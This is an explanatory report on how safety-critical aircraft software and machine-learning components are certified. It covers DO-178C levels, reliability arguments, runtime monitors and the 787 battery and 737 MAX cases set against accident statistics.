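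### Strong evidence from before the test

Engineers normally know a lot about a program before they test it. They may have reviewed the design, analyzed the code, or proved mathematically that it matches its specification. In Bayesian terms, this knowledge goes into the prior, and a strong enough prior can make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini asked how strong the prior would have to be to meet a much easier requirement after a 1,000-hour test. The requirement was an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their example, the observer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46 percent, and the test raises it to 50 percent.

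Another approach is to ask whether the program might contain no dangerous bugs at all. Rushby suggests that, after 10^8 hours without a catastrophic failure, it is almost easier to believe that the A320's software is perfect than that it contains faults that rarely cause failures. Proofs and reviews also more naturally support a claim of perfection than a claim that the failure rate is some tiny number.

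Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a program has no fatal bug, and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. In the worst case, a program with a fatal bug would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is often enough to be dangerous but rarely enough that it could easily have passed the test. Averaging over both possibilities gives a failure rate of about 4 × 10^-6 per hour, roughly 4,000 times the limit. To bring it down to 10^-9, the engineer would have to be about 99.997 percent sure before the test that the program had no fatal bug.

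After 10^8 hours without a failure, the same 90 percent confidence that the system is perfect would give an average failure rate of about 4 × 10^-10 per hour in the least favorable case, which is within the limit. Such confidence can therefore support the target when combined with a long service record. But the system has to fly those 10^8 hours first, and the engineer has to justify the 90 percent.

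Proofs are the obvious source for such a figure, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings that may leave out something important. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a proof justifies 90 percent confidence or 99.997 percent. Littlewood recalls a regulator who told him he did believe the A320's flight control system was a 10^-9 system. Littlewood thought a rigorous argument for such a claim would justify very little confidence in it.

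Combining a good development record, a test without failures and a proof gives more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement was modest and still left a large gap. In the 2011 review they wrote that the limit on what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical. A nuclear protection system might consist of a few lines of code, while an air traffic control network is vast. They set no fixed limit, although later writers often credited them with one of 10^-4 or 10^-5 failures per demand.

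### Asking less of the software

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could relax the reliability requirement to a level they can test, or they could give up on measuring reliability by experiment.

The British nuclear industry took the first course. Its guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Confirming that level at 99 percent confidence would take about 46,000 tests without a failure. The Sizewell B power station needed a protection system that failed no more than once in ten million demands, so its designers combined a software system with a separate hardwired one.

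They first asked for 10^-4 from the software and 10^-3 from the hardwired system. According to Littlewood, the regulators were not confident enough in the software to accept 10^-4, but they accepted 10^-3. They licensed the plant after deciding that the hardwired system was ten times better than they had thought, which brought the total back to 10^-7. This calculation still assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is easier to believe of software and wiring than of two programs.

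A protection system of this kind only has to act when something else goes wrong, and it can then shut the reactor down. An airplane in flight has no equivalent safe state, and its flight controls must work continuously, so aircraft designers cannot copy this arrangement directly. Aviation regulators took the second course, approving software without requiring a figure for how often its errors will cause failures.

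## How are software and machine learning certified without a failure probability?

Aviation regulators judge software by how its developers wrote and checked it. Engineers call this development assurance, and in a safety assessment it replaces the failure rate they would use for a pump or a valve.

Daniels and Tudor name corrosion, fatigue and fungus as causes of hardware failure that have no counterpart in software. A program fails because someone made a mistake in specifying, designing or coding it, and redundant channels that run the same program share the mistake. Custom microchips can fail in much the same way, because engineers design them in something close to a programming language. A companion standard, DO-254, covers these chips.

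### The five software levels

The standard for software is DO-178C, which the American standards organization RTCA issued in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as a means of compliance. Its core is almost the same as that of DO-178B, from 1992.

A manufacturer first identifies the worst failure condition that a software error could cause or contribute to. That condition determines the software level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those need an independent check.

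| Level | Worst failure condition | Limit on that condition per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
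| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The third column applies to the failure condition, not to the software. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, though the allowed probability is a hundred times lower, and it would be hard to argue that meeting two more objectives makes a program a hundred times more reliable. DO-178C warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so safety engineers cannot use the levels as if they were hardware failure rates. It also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or from how fast testers find defects, because its committee had no confidence in the available methods.

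The design of the whole system can lower the level required of a single program. Under ARP 4754, the SAE guidelines from the section on compliance, a manufacturer can develop one item to level A and another to a lower level, or both to level B, if the two are developed independently and a catastrophe would require both to go wrong.

### What level A demands

Developers write high-level requirements based on what the system needs the program to do, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. They also record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check each requirement. Reviewers can use these records to find requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which may do something unintended.

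Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, called structural coverage. If the tests never reached some part of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Level A requires the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

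Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the left and right landing gear both carry weight, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". In a test with weight on both sides, the program correctly allows reverse thrust, and in a test with weight on neither, it correctly blocks it. These two tests run every statement and take the decision both ways, so they provide the coverage required for levels C and B without revealing the mistake. For level A, testers must also try weight on the left only and on the right only. The faulty program allows reverse thrust in both cases, so it fails. Level A coverage of a decision with ten conditions takes as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 to test every combination.

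At level A, independence means that someone other than the author verifies most of this work, including the requirements, the code and the test results. Developers also have to check the compiled program for instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to anything in the source code.

All of these checks compare the program with its requirements, so they are much weaker at catching a wrong requirement. According to Daniels and Tudor, a requirement much like the one in the example contributed to an Airbus A320 overrunning the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The ground spoilers and thrust reversers could deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered weight, which happened late. The software did exactly what the requirement specified. Daniels and Tudor describe a similar problem in the overrun of another A320 at São Paulo in 2007, and they call requirements the weak link in avionics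 software.

### Does the process support a claim of 10^-9?

Leaving software out of a fault tree is arithmetically the same as giving it a failure probability of zero. If the hardware analysis puts the loss of flight control at 4 × 10^-10 per hour, the airplane meets the 10^-9 limit only if software errors add less than 6 × 10^-10. A regulator who accepts the analysis therefore accepts that software errors stay below that figure, even though nobody has calculated their rate. Ladkin (2005) wrote in *Taking Software Seriously* that for the most critical aircraft systems, someone has to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of at most one in a billion hours for the device running the software.

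Critics doubt that following a process can justify this. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) contrasts software with factory production. A factory can sample its products to learn how good its process is, then infer the quality of the products it didn't sample. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one program is of little use in judging the next. The committee agreed that a better process can lead to better software, but thought the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability. Ladkin went further and wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a process model and product quality.

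In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, applies the criticism to aviation. He writes that MC/DC coverage is extremely costly and that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. His article draws heavily on the National Research Council's study, so it is not independent support for it. The "or" example above shows that MC/DC can catch a mistake that weaker coverage misses, but not how often programmers make that mistake or whether an ordinary review would have caught it more cheaply.

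The Council and Jackson would have developers state which properties a system must have, then argue from evidence about that particular system that it has them. The Council calls this argument a dependability case, similar to what other industries call a safety case, and suggests that reviewing it should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to construct. According to Jackson, Britain's Ministry of Defence already requires its contractors to justify software this way. Better arguments would not necessarily justify the one-in-a-billion figure, though. Ladkin thinks that mathematical methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors but cannot support claims of ultra-low failure rates either, and that it is best simply to give up such claims.

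Daniels and Tudor defend the process mainly with the service record in the last section. They also argue that verification has improved, citing a 2018 blind trial on automotive software by a group at Warwick University. The organizers planted 48 errors in six functions. Human reviewers, a commercial checking tool and a tool based on mathematical proof each found all 48. The proof tool did so 60 to 80 percent faster, but Tudor works for the company that makes it, so the speed figures need independent confirmation. The proof tool also found a 49th error that nobody had planted and that the other two methods apparently missed. Finding every planted error is therefore weak evidence that no errors remain.

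EASA representatives have said that they would not accept development assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that causes total loss of flight control. They said this at a meeting that Daniels or Tudor attended, and EASA had taken the same position in a 2014 draft that it never formally issued. The draft relied on a position paper on software certification that has since lapsed, and Daniels and Tudor argue that the research cited in that paper does not support EASA's view. When Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022, the FAA and EASA still disagreed about the value of separately written software.

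### The "possibly perfect" argument

Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby answer the critics with the idea, from the last section, that a program may have no faults at all. A development process is aimed at removing faults, so it could reasonably support a probability that none are left. The chance of failure is then

P(failure) = P(the program has a fault) × P(failure, if it has a fault)

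Reviews, proofs and coverage provide evidence about the first factor, and testing and service provide evidence about the second. A safety engineer can put the product of the two factors into a fault tree, but not a software level. On this reading, a higher level justifies more confidence that the program is free of faults.

The argument is most useful for systems with two channels, which Littlewood and Rushby analyzed in a 2012 paper. Suppose either channel alone can keep the system safe. Channel A is complicated, and testing shows that it fails on a fraction pA of demands. Channel B is so simple that its developers can plausibly claim it is perfect, and the probability that they are wrong is pB. The chance that the system fails on a random demand is then no more than pA × pB.

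Multiplying A's failure rate by the probability that B contains a fault is safe, because whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would not be safe, because programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. The product covers the worst case, in which a faulty B fails every time A does. If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has one chance in 1,000 of containing a fault, the system fails at most once in ten million demands. The designers of Sizewell B needed that figure, and this method reaches it without assuming that the two programs fail independently.

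The assessor's doubts about channel A and channel B may rise together, because the same wrong requirement could defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding an allowance for a shared mistake to the product. If the assessor puts the chance of such a mistake at 1 in 100,000, the total can't be lower than 10^-5, however good the two channels are.

Ladkin collected some of the best defect rates in the industry, from the British company Praxis. Praxis recorded 0.22 defects per thousand lines of code on a system that helps helicopters land on ships, and 0.04 on a smart card project. If defects were scattered at random, these rates would give the following chances that a program has no defects.

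| Lines of code | At 0.22 defects per thousand | At 0.04 defects per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 67% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 2% |

The table is rough. Defects tend to cluster, so more programs may be free of them than if they were scattered at random. Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80 percent of the components showed no defects. Many defects are also harmless. However, the rates count only the defects that somebody found. Even so, it seems reasonable to hope that a program of a thousand lines is perfect, but unlikely that one of a hundred thousand lines is.

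Even a good chance of perfection is not enough to reach 10^-9, because the second factor also has to be small. As the last section explained, 90 percent confidence needs something like 10^8 hours of failure-free service. Critics can also object that nobody has measured how often level A programs are free of faults, so the 90 percent is as much a judgment as the 10^-9 was. Still, the argument replaces a claim that no one can check with one that a long record of finished programs could in principle test.

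### Why machine learning does not fit DO-178C

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's outputs match a large collection of examples. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why the usual checks do not work on such a program.

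Much of what the developers want from the network is implicit in the training examples, so there are fewer written requirements to trace. Reviewers cannot link an individual weight to a requirement, or work out what the weights do by reading them. Structural coverage becomes meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage of a network that gets almost every other input wrong.

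EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", a set of planned activities meant to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers must check that their data are complete, accurate, correctly labeled and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. They test the trained model on data it has not seen and show that converting it to run on the aircraft's computer does not change its behavior. EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model might perform on new inputs. Engineers call the process W-shaped because it adds a second V, for the data and training, to the usual V-shaped development process.

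The FAA is concerned that the standard now in preparation emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished model. This resembles the critics' objection to DO-178. The FAA expects manufacturers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also expects them to show that the deployed system meets those requirements.

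Learned components are therefore assessed with probabilities after all, and their measured error rates are far above 10^-9. Suppose a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images makes no mistakes on a million independent test images. This gives 95 percent confidence that it errs on fewer than about three images in a million. At ten images a second, the camera takes 36,000 an hour, so the result still allows an error about every nine hours. Most errors would do no harm, because a new image arrives a tenth of a second later. But the network will tend to repeat a mistake while the scene stays nearly the same, so its designers cannot treat successive images as independent and multiply their error rates.

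### What regulators allow so far

Aviation authorities have responded mainly by keeping learned components away from the most dangerous failure conditions.

| Source of the policy | Highest level for machine learning | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's initial policy | C | Supervised, finished before deployment |
| First issue of ARP6983/ED-324 | C | Supervised, finished before deployment |
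| FAA's first steps | D | Finished before deployment |

In supervised learning, the training examples come with the right answers. Level C, the highest level allowed in the first two rows, is a factor of 10,000 away from the catastrophic limit.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first reject applications in which learned components have software level A or B. EASA separately classifies AI by how much people stay involved. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates with them and may act under their oversight, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation that works with little or no human intervention in real time. A system that only advises the pilot is Level 1 even if following bad advice could be dangerous.

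EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on November 10, 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for what EASA calls AI trustworthiness, and responds to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 10, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, that public comments closed in March 2026, and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

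The AI Act relies on sector legislation to bring AI requirements into civil aviation, rather than imposing its high-risk rules on aircraft directly. The duties for AI safety components in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Meanwhile, EASA's latest concept paper, released in June 2026, extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

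SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a common standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by their joint committee, manufacturers cannot use the draft if their hazard assessment calls for anything above level C, and it excludes systems that keep learning in service. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and planned a second issue to cover more techniques. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes the regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

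The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. A model that makes an acceptable number of errors is not correct in the sense DO-178C uses for ordinary code, so in practice "correct" has to mean that the model meets its performance requirements.

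The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its approach as incremental, starting with narrow, low-criticality applications such as advisory functions at level D. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the FAA will at first approve only the learned kind. The FAA prefers to settle new questions project by project within existing rules and write general standards afterwards.

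Its first example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally intensive algorithm with a small neural network, and chose this function because little could go wrong. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show compliance, using evidence about the training data, the conditions of use and the network's measured performance. The FAA did not relax the assurance requirements for the network's level.

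CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI program manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify a system in early 2026 that uses AI to detect other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service.

### Monitors and backups

A learned component with a high error rate can still be part of a safe system if something else catches its errors. Suppose a neural network proposes a dangerous flight path once in 1,000 flight hours, a million times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. A conventional monitor checks each proposal and switches to a conventional backup when it finds a problem. For the system to reach 10^-9 per flight hour, the monitor can let through no more than one dangerous proposal in a million.

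Monitoring is easiest when checking an answer is much simpler than finding it. A short program can use the airplane's position and a terrain map to calculate whether a proposed path keeps a safe distance from the ground, without having to find the best path. Engineers can develop such a program to level A and perhaps prove that it matches its specification.

Littlewood and Rushby extended their argument to monitored systems of this kind. If the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault, the combined failure rate is at most 10^-6 per hour. Reaching 10^-9 would require a one-in-a-million chance of a fault, which no existing evidence justifies. Under the normal aviation method, engineers would leave errors in the monitor's software out of the calculation and count only hardware failures. If the monitor's hardware had a one-in-a-million chance of not working when the network failed,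 the total would be 10^-9. Both calculations rely entirely on the conventional monitor to lower the failure rate, but the second meets the target only because it assumes that the monitor's software is perfect.

Some errors have no simple check. If a network fails to detect another airplane in a camera image, a monitor can catch the error only if it has its own way of finding airplanes, such as radar or radio signals from the other aircraft. A second network trained on similar images might well miss the same airplane.

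A monitor will also reject some good answers. If it hands control to the backup during one hour in 100, the backup's chance of a catastrophic failure in each of those hours can be at most 10^-7. The handover itself can also be risky, as it was on the VC10. The safest arrangement is a backup that could meet the limit alone. The network then makes the airplane more efficient or easier to fly but adds nothing to the safety case.

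Regulators have not settled how much credit a manufacturer can take for a monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not allow a learned component a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. So a manufacturer cannot assume that the usual approach under ARP 4754, in which one item can have a lower level if the item paired with it has a high one, will work for a neural network.

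In the Collins function, the pilot is the monitor, and the FAA does not assign a probability to pilot error. This works for an altitude recommendation because a pilot can easily reject a bad one. But the National Research Council warned that users can become dependent on features they previously managed without. Its example was a cockpit moving map, which is not generally critical to flight but which a pilot might come to rely on. If pilots stopped questioning an advisory network, its errors would be more serious than its level D classification assumes, even if nobody had changed the software.

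## Have airliners met the target in service?

System failures on large jets cause far fewer fatal accidents in total than the British regulators allowed for. Nobody can show that the 10^-9 limit on a single failure condition has been met, because large jets have not yet flown enough hours in total to test it. In at least two cases, the Boeing 787's battery and a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety assessment was badly wrong.

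### Accident rates today

The best public data on large jets are in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The summary covers jets heavier than 60,000 pounds, except those built in China and the former Soviet Union, and leaves out sabotage, hijacking and military action. These jets flew 78.3 million hours on 33.1 million flights in 2025. From 2016 to 2025 they had 306 accidents, 31 of them fatal.

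The industry usually publishes accident rates per flight, because most of the risk comes near the ground. On a 1.5-hour flight, landing takes about 1 percent of the time but accounts for 35 percent of fatal accidents, while cruising takes 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent. The British figures are per hour, so comparing the two requires converting flights to hours. Boeing's counts and rates for each region imply about 285 million flights over the decade. If those flights averaged about 2.4 hours, as flights did in 2025, they totaled roughly 670 million hours.

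| Large jets, 2016 to 2025 | Number | Approximate rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 306 | 4.6 × 10^-7 |
| Airplane damaged beyond repair (hull loss) | 81 | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| Fatal accidents | 31 | 4.6 × 10^-8 |
| Fatal accidents with hull loss | 24 | 3.6 × 10^-8 |
| Fatal accidents due to a system or component | 5 | 7.5 × 10^-9 |

At the British starting rate of 10^-6 severe accidents per hour, 670 million hours would have brought 670 severe accidents, 67 of them caused by systems. The actual fatal accident rate is about a twentieth of the starting rate. It isn't clear which row best matches what the British meant by a severe accident, but even the rate for all hull losses is about an eighth of the starting rate.

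IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses a wider count that includes turboprops and airplanes down to 5,700 kilograms. It recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. Fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025. If the flights in IATA's count average two hours, the 2021 to 2025 rate is about 9 × 10^-8 fatal accidents per flight hour, roughly twice the rate for large jets.

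Older data suggest that the British starting rate was about right. Bond gives fatal accident rates from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, that work out to 1.7 × 10^-6 per hour in 1975 and 7 × 10^-7 in 2002. The 1975 figure lies between the British one per million hours and the four per million in Vincent's account. Bond's figure for 2003 is more than four times his figure for 2002, but he describes 2003 as a year of progress, so the 2003 figure is probably a mistake or covers a different set of flights.

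### How many accidents systems cause

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of regulators and manufacturers, assigns each fatal accident to one principal category. Adding up Boeing's regional tables gives five of the 31 accidents under failure of a system or component. That is 16 percent, somewhat more than the 10 percent the British assumed. The rate of these accidents, about 7.5 × 10^-9 per hour, is less than a tenth of the 10^-7 the British allowed for all of an airplane's systems.

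Some of the five may not belong in this comparison. Two were engine failures, and the FAA's probability limits do not apply to a burst engine rotor. Seven of the 31 fatal accidents did not destroy the airplane. An accident counts as fatal if one person dies, but a single death would not normally make a failure condition catastrophic.

The count also leaves out accidents that may belong in it. The tables list no system failures among airlines in Asia and the Pacific, so the 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX must be under another heading, presumably loss of control in flight, which describes what the airplane did but not why. EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed in 2016, was in the "unknown" category until recently and now counts as a fire. Boeing excludes accidents whose cause is undetermined, so it omits Air India Flight 171, which crashed in 2025 with 241 deaths on board.

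If all three of these accidents counted as system failures, the total would be eight in 670 million hours, or 1.2 × 10^-8 per hour. Those eight would be a quarter of fatal accidents, but their rate would be only about an eighth of the British allowance. Bond found a higher share for 2005, when 11 of 34 fatal accidents had technical or maintenance causes. He included accidents in which such a cause was one of several.

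The accident rate also depends on who flies the airplanes. According to IATA, jets of African airlines had 5.37 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, and jets of North Asian airlines had 0.14. The fleets differ in age and type, but design differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 38. Most of the gap must come from maintenance, training, airports and weather, which a system safety assessment cannot control.

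### Why the record cannot confirm 10^-9

The jets in these statistics have flown 1,969 million hours since 1959. Even if a particular failure condition had never occurred in that time, the formula from the section on testing would give 95 percent confidence only that its rate was below 1.5 × 10^-9 per hour. Lowering that bound to 10^-9 would take another 13 years of flying at the 2025 pace without the failure.

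In practice the record for any one failure condition is much shorter, because an analyst can count only the hours flown by airplanes with the same equipment.

An average across failure conditions does not show whether each one met the target. If every airplane had one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, the rate of 7.5 × 10^-9 for all systems together would average about 7.5 × 10^-11 for each. But a single failure condition on the 737 MAX caused two of the decade's six fatal system accidents (counting Lion Air). Those two crashes killed 346 of the 1,115 people who died aboard large jets in those ten years.

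Accident statistics also miss failure conditions that kill no one. One of the most informative failures of the past twenty years occurred on a parked airplane and is not counted among the fatal accidents.

### The 787 battery

Boeing gave the 787 two large lithium-ion batteries. One was the main battery and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. On January 7, 2013, after passengers had left a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin and a mechanic found the auxiliary power unit's battery on fire. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan, after its main battery failed. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) gives the fullest account of what went wrong in the safety assessment.

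Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst its seal and release gas or smoke) about once in 10 million flight hours. Both incidents involved venting, and the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second one happened. That is one event every 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000, or about one in 19,000 if the prediction applied to each battery separately.

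The prediction came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. The arithmetic may well have been reasonable. If those cells had all run continuously for two years, their 245 million hours without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that a battery of eight such cells vents less often than about once in 10 million hours.

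The error was assuming that cells on an airplane would behave like cells on the ground. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments. Unlike the industrial cells, for example, the cells on the 787 went through changes in altitude. The board thought the companies should have compared the two uses in a structured analysis backed by tests.

Boeing made a more serious error about what would happen after a cell failed. Its hazard assessment classified battery venting with fire as catastrophic, and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous. Boeing believed that only overcharging could start a fire, so it required overcharging to be extremely improbable, at 10^-9 per flight hour. It expected an internal short circuit to make one cell release smoke, which the ventilation system could handle.

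That belief rested largely on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented, and its neighbors warmed but did not vent. The battery was a preproduction model, and GS Yuasa had not grounded it as it would be on the airplane. GS Yuasa also ran the test at the temperature of a typical flight, although the battery was approved to operate at up to 158°F.

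After the Boston fire, the NTSB and a testing laboratory repeated the experiment at 158°F. This time the first cell went into thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature, which spread to every other cell in the battery. Japanese investigators tested three more batteries. Thermal runaway spread in the two they grounded, one at 158°F and the other at only 86°F, but not in the ungrounded one.

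Boeing had also taken the 158°F limit from the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other airplanes. The new cells began to heat themselves at 144°F, so the approved range included temperatures at which they were becoming unstable.

The spread of heat between cells was a common cause that Boeing had ruled out in its assessment. Because of it, a single short circuit could lead to a condition Boeing classified as catastrophic. Under the single-failure rule, which was then FAA policy, that would have made the design unacceptable whatever the calculated rate of short circuits. But Boeing stated in its assessment that no single failure of the batteries could have a catastrophic effect. The NTSB notes that FAA engineers and Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf missed the problem in several reviews.

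Boeing changed the design of the 787's battery to stop a short circuit from spreading. It also put each battery in a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the airplane, in case the whole battery failed anyway. In April 2013, the FAA required these changes before American 787s could fly again.

### The 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. In both accidents, a faulty sensor led the airplane's software to push the nose down repeatedly.

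The software is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moves the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up and the wings meet the air at a steep angle. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement per command.

AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, reproduces the main certification findings from *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators. Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would move the stabilizer when it shouldn't, and classified this failure condition as major in normal flight. Its process required a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, so Boeing did neither for this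 one.

The classification also made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The single-failure rule covers only catastrophic conditions, and the limit for a major one is on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour. If a sensor failed in this way that often, it would cause an average of ten false activations per million flight hours. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, it would have had to add another sensor or some other protection, however rarely the sensor failed.

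Boeing rated the condition as major because it expected pilots to recognize and correct the problem. AirlineRatings, an airline safety site, quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". The investigators also found that Boeing had not fully reviewed the several cockpit effects that could accompany the failure. Because of the lower classification, Boeing also did not test the full 2.5 degrees of movement.

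As the first section explained, the FAA assigns no probability to pilot error and assumes a correct response if a review finds that reasonable. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and a wrong response leads to a crash, pilots have to respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep the crash rate at 10^-9 per hour. It seems unlikely that any expert review could establish a figure like that, particularly for crews dealing with several warnings at once.

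*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that design alone would not have caused the disaster. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) mentions poor pilot training as well as the faulty sensor. But a failure condition that kills everyone on board when the crew is poorly trained is still catastrophic, and a manufacturer cannot choose the crews that fly its airplanes.

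Bad luck does not explain two such crashes either. Even if the MAX fleet had flown 10 million hours by March 2019, far more than it had, a condition with a probability of 10^-9 per hour would have had about a one in 20,000 chance of occurring two or more times. The crashes did not contradict a numerical prediction, however, because Boeing had treated the condition as one that did not need a detailed calculation.

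### How a few wrong assessments affect the average

The two safety assessments failed at different steps. For the 787, the failure rate was based on data from the wrong environment, and the fault tree left out the way the fire started. For the MAX, the first step, the hazard assessment, was wrong, so the later steps that might have revealed the danger never took place. More precise multiplication would not have helped in either case.

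Errors like these can dominate the total risk even if they are rare. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 failure conditions have a true probability well below 10^-9 per hour, but the other one was misjudged and occurs once in 100,000 hours. The average across all 1,000 is then about 10^-8 per hour, ten times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the misjudged condition.

The real average is much better than that, partly because a bad assessment is usually discovered before the end of a fleet's life. Regulators grounded the 787 nine days after the first battery incident and the MAX within days of the second crash. The accident rate therefore depends on how quickly people notice wrong assessments as well as how often engineers make them.

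### Feeding service experience back

The accident record for airliners as a group supports the FAA's 2024 judgment that its approach as a whole has produced acceptably safe airplanes. There were five or perhaps eight fatal system accidents in a decade, far fewer than the 67 the British allowance would have permitted.

The FAA was not entirely satisfied, though. In the rule it issued the same year, it responded to four NTSB recommendations. Two, from 1999, concerned rudders that could fail or controls that could jam. One from 2002 dealt with parts that wear out. The fourth, about justifying assumptions in safety assessments, came from the 787 investigation in 2014. The rule and its guidance came 10 to 25 years after the recommendations.

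Bond argued in 2006 that the industry was not doing enough to learn from its airplanes. He proposed a shared database where airlines would report failures. Each report would update the part's failure rate in his model, which would then check whether the system still met its requirements and alert the people responsible if it did not.

Bond was worried partly because traffic was growing, and he warned that if flights doubled while the accident rate stayed the same, the industry could have a catastrophic accident with a large airliner about once a week. That did not happen. According to Boeing, the fatal accident rate for large jets was 60 percent lower in 2016 to 2025 than in the decade before, while the number of flights rose by 22 percent. But an improving average does not show that his criticism was wrong, since the 787 and the MAX entered service after he wrote.

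His model would probably have worked well for the 787's battery. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one venting event in 52,000 hours was about 0.5 percent, so the Boston fire alone was strong evidence against the prediction. The FAA saw this without a database, announcing a review of the airplane's critical systems four days after the fire and acting on the batteries when the second one failed.

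The MAX error would have been harder to catch. Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as major, so the limit was about 10^-5 per hour. Even several false activations in the first million hours would have been within that limit, and comparing only failure rates would have revealed no problem. The fleet's experience instead contradicted the classification. Catching this kind of error requires checking after each serious event whether its effects were worse than the hazard assessment assumed, even if the failure was no more frequent than expected. The Lion Air crash provided that evidence more than four months before the second crash.

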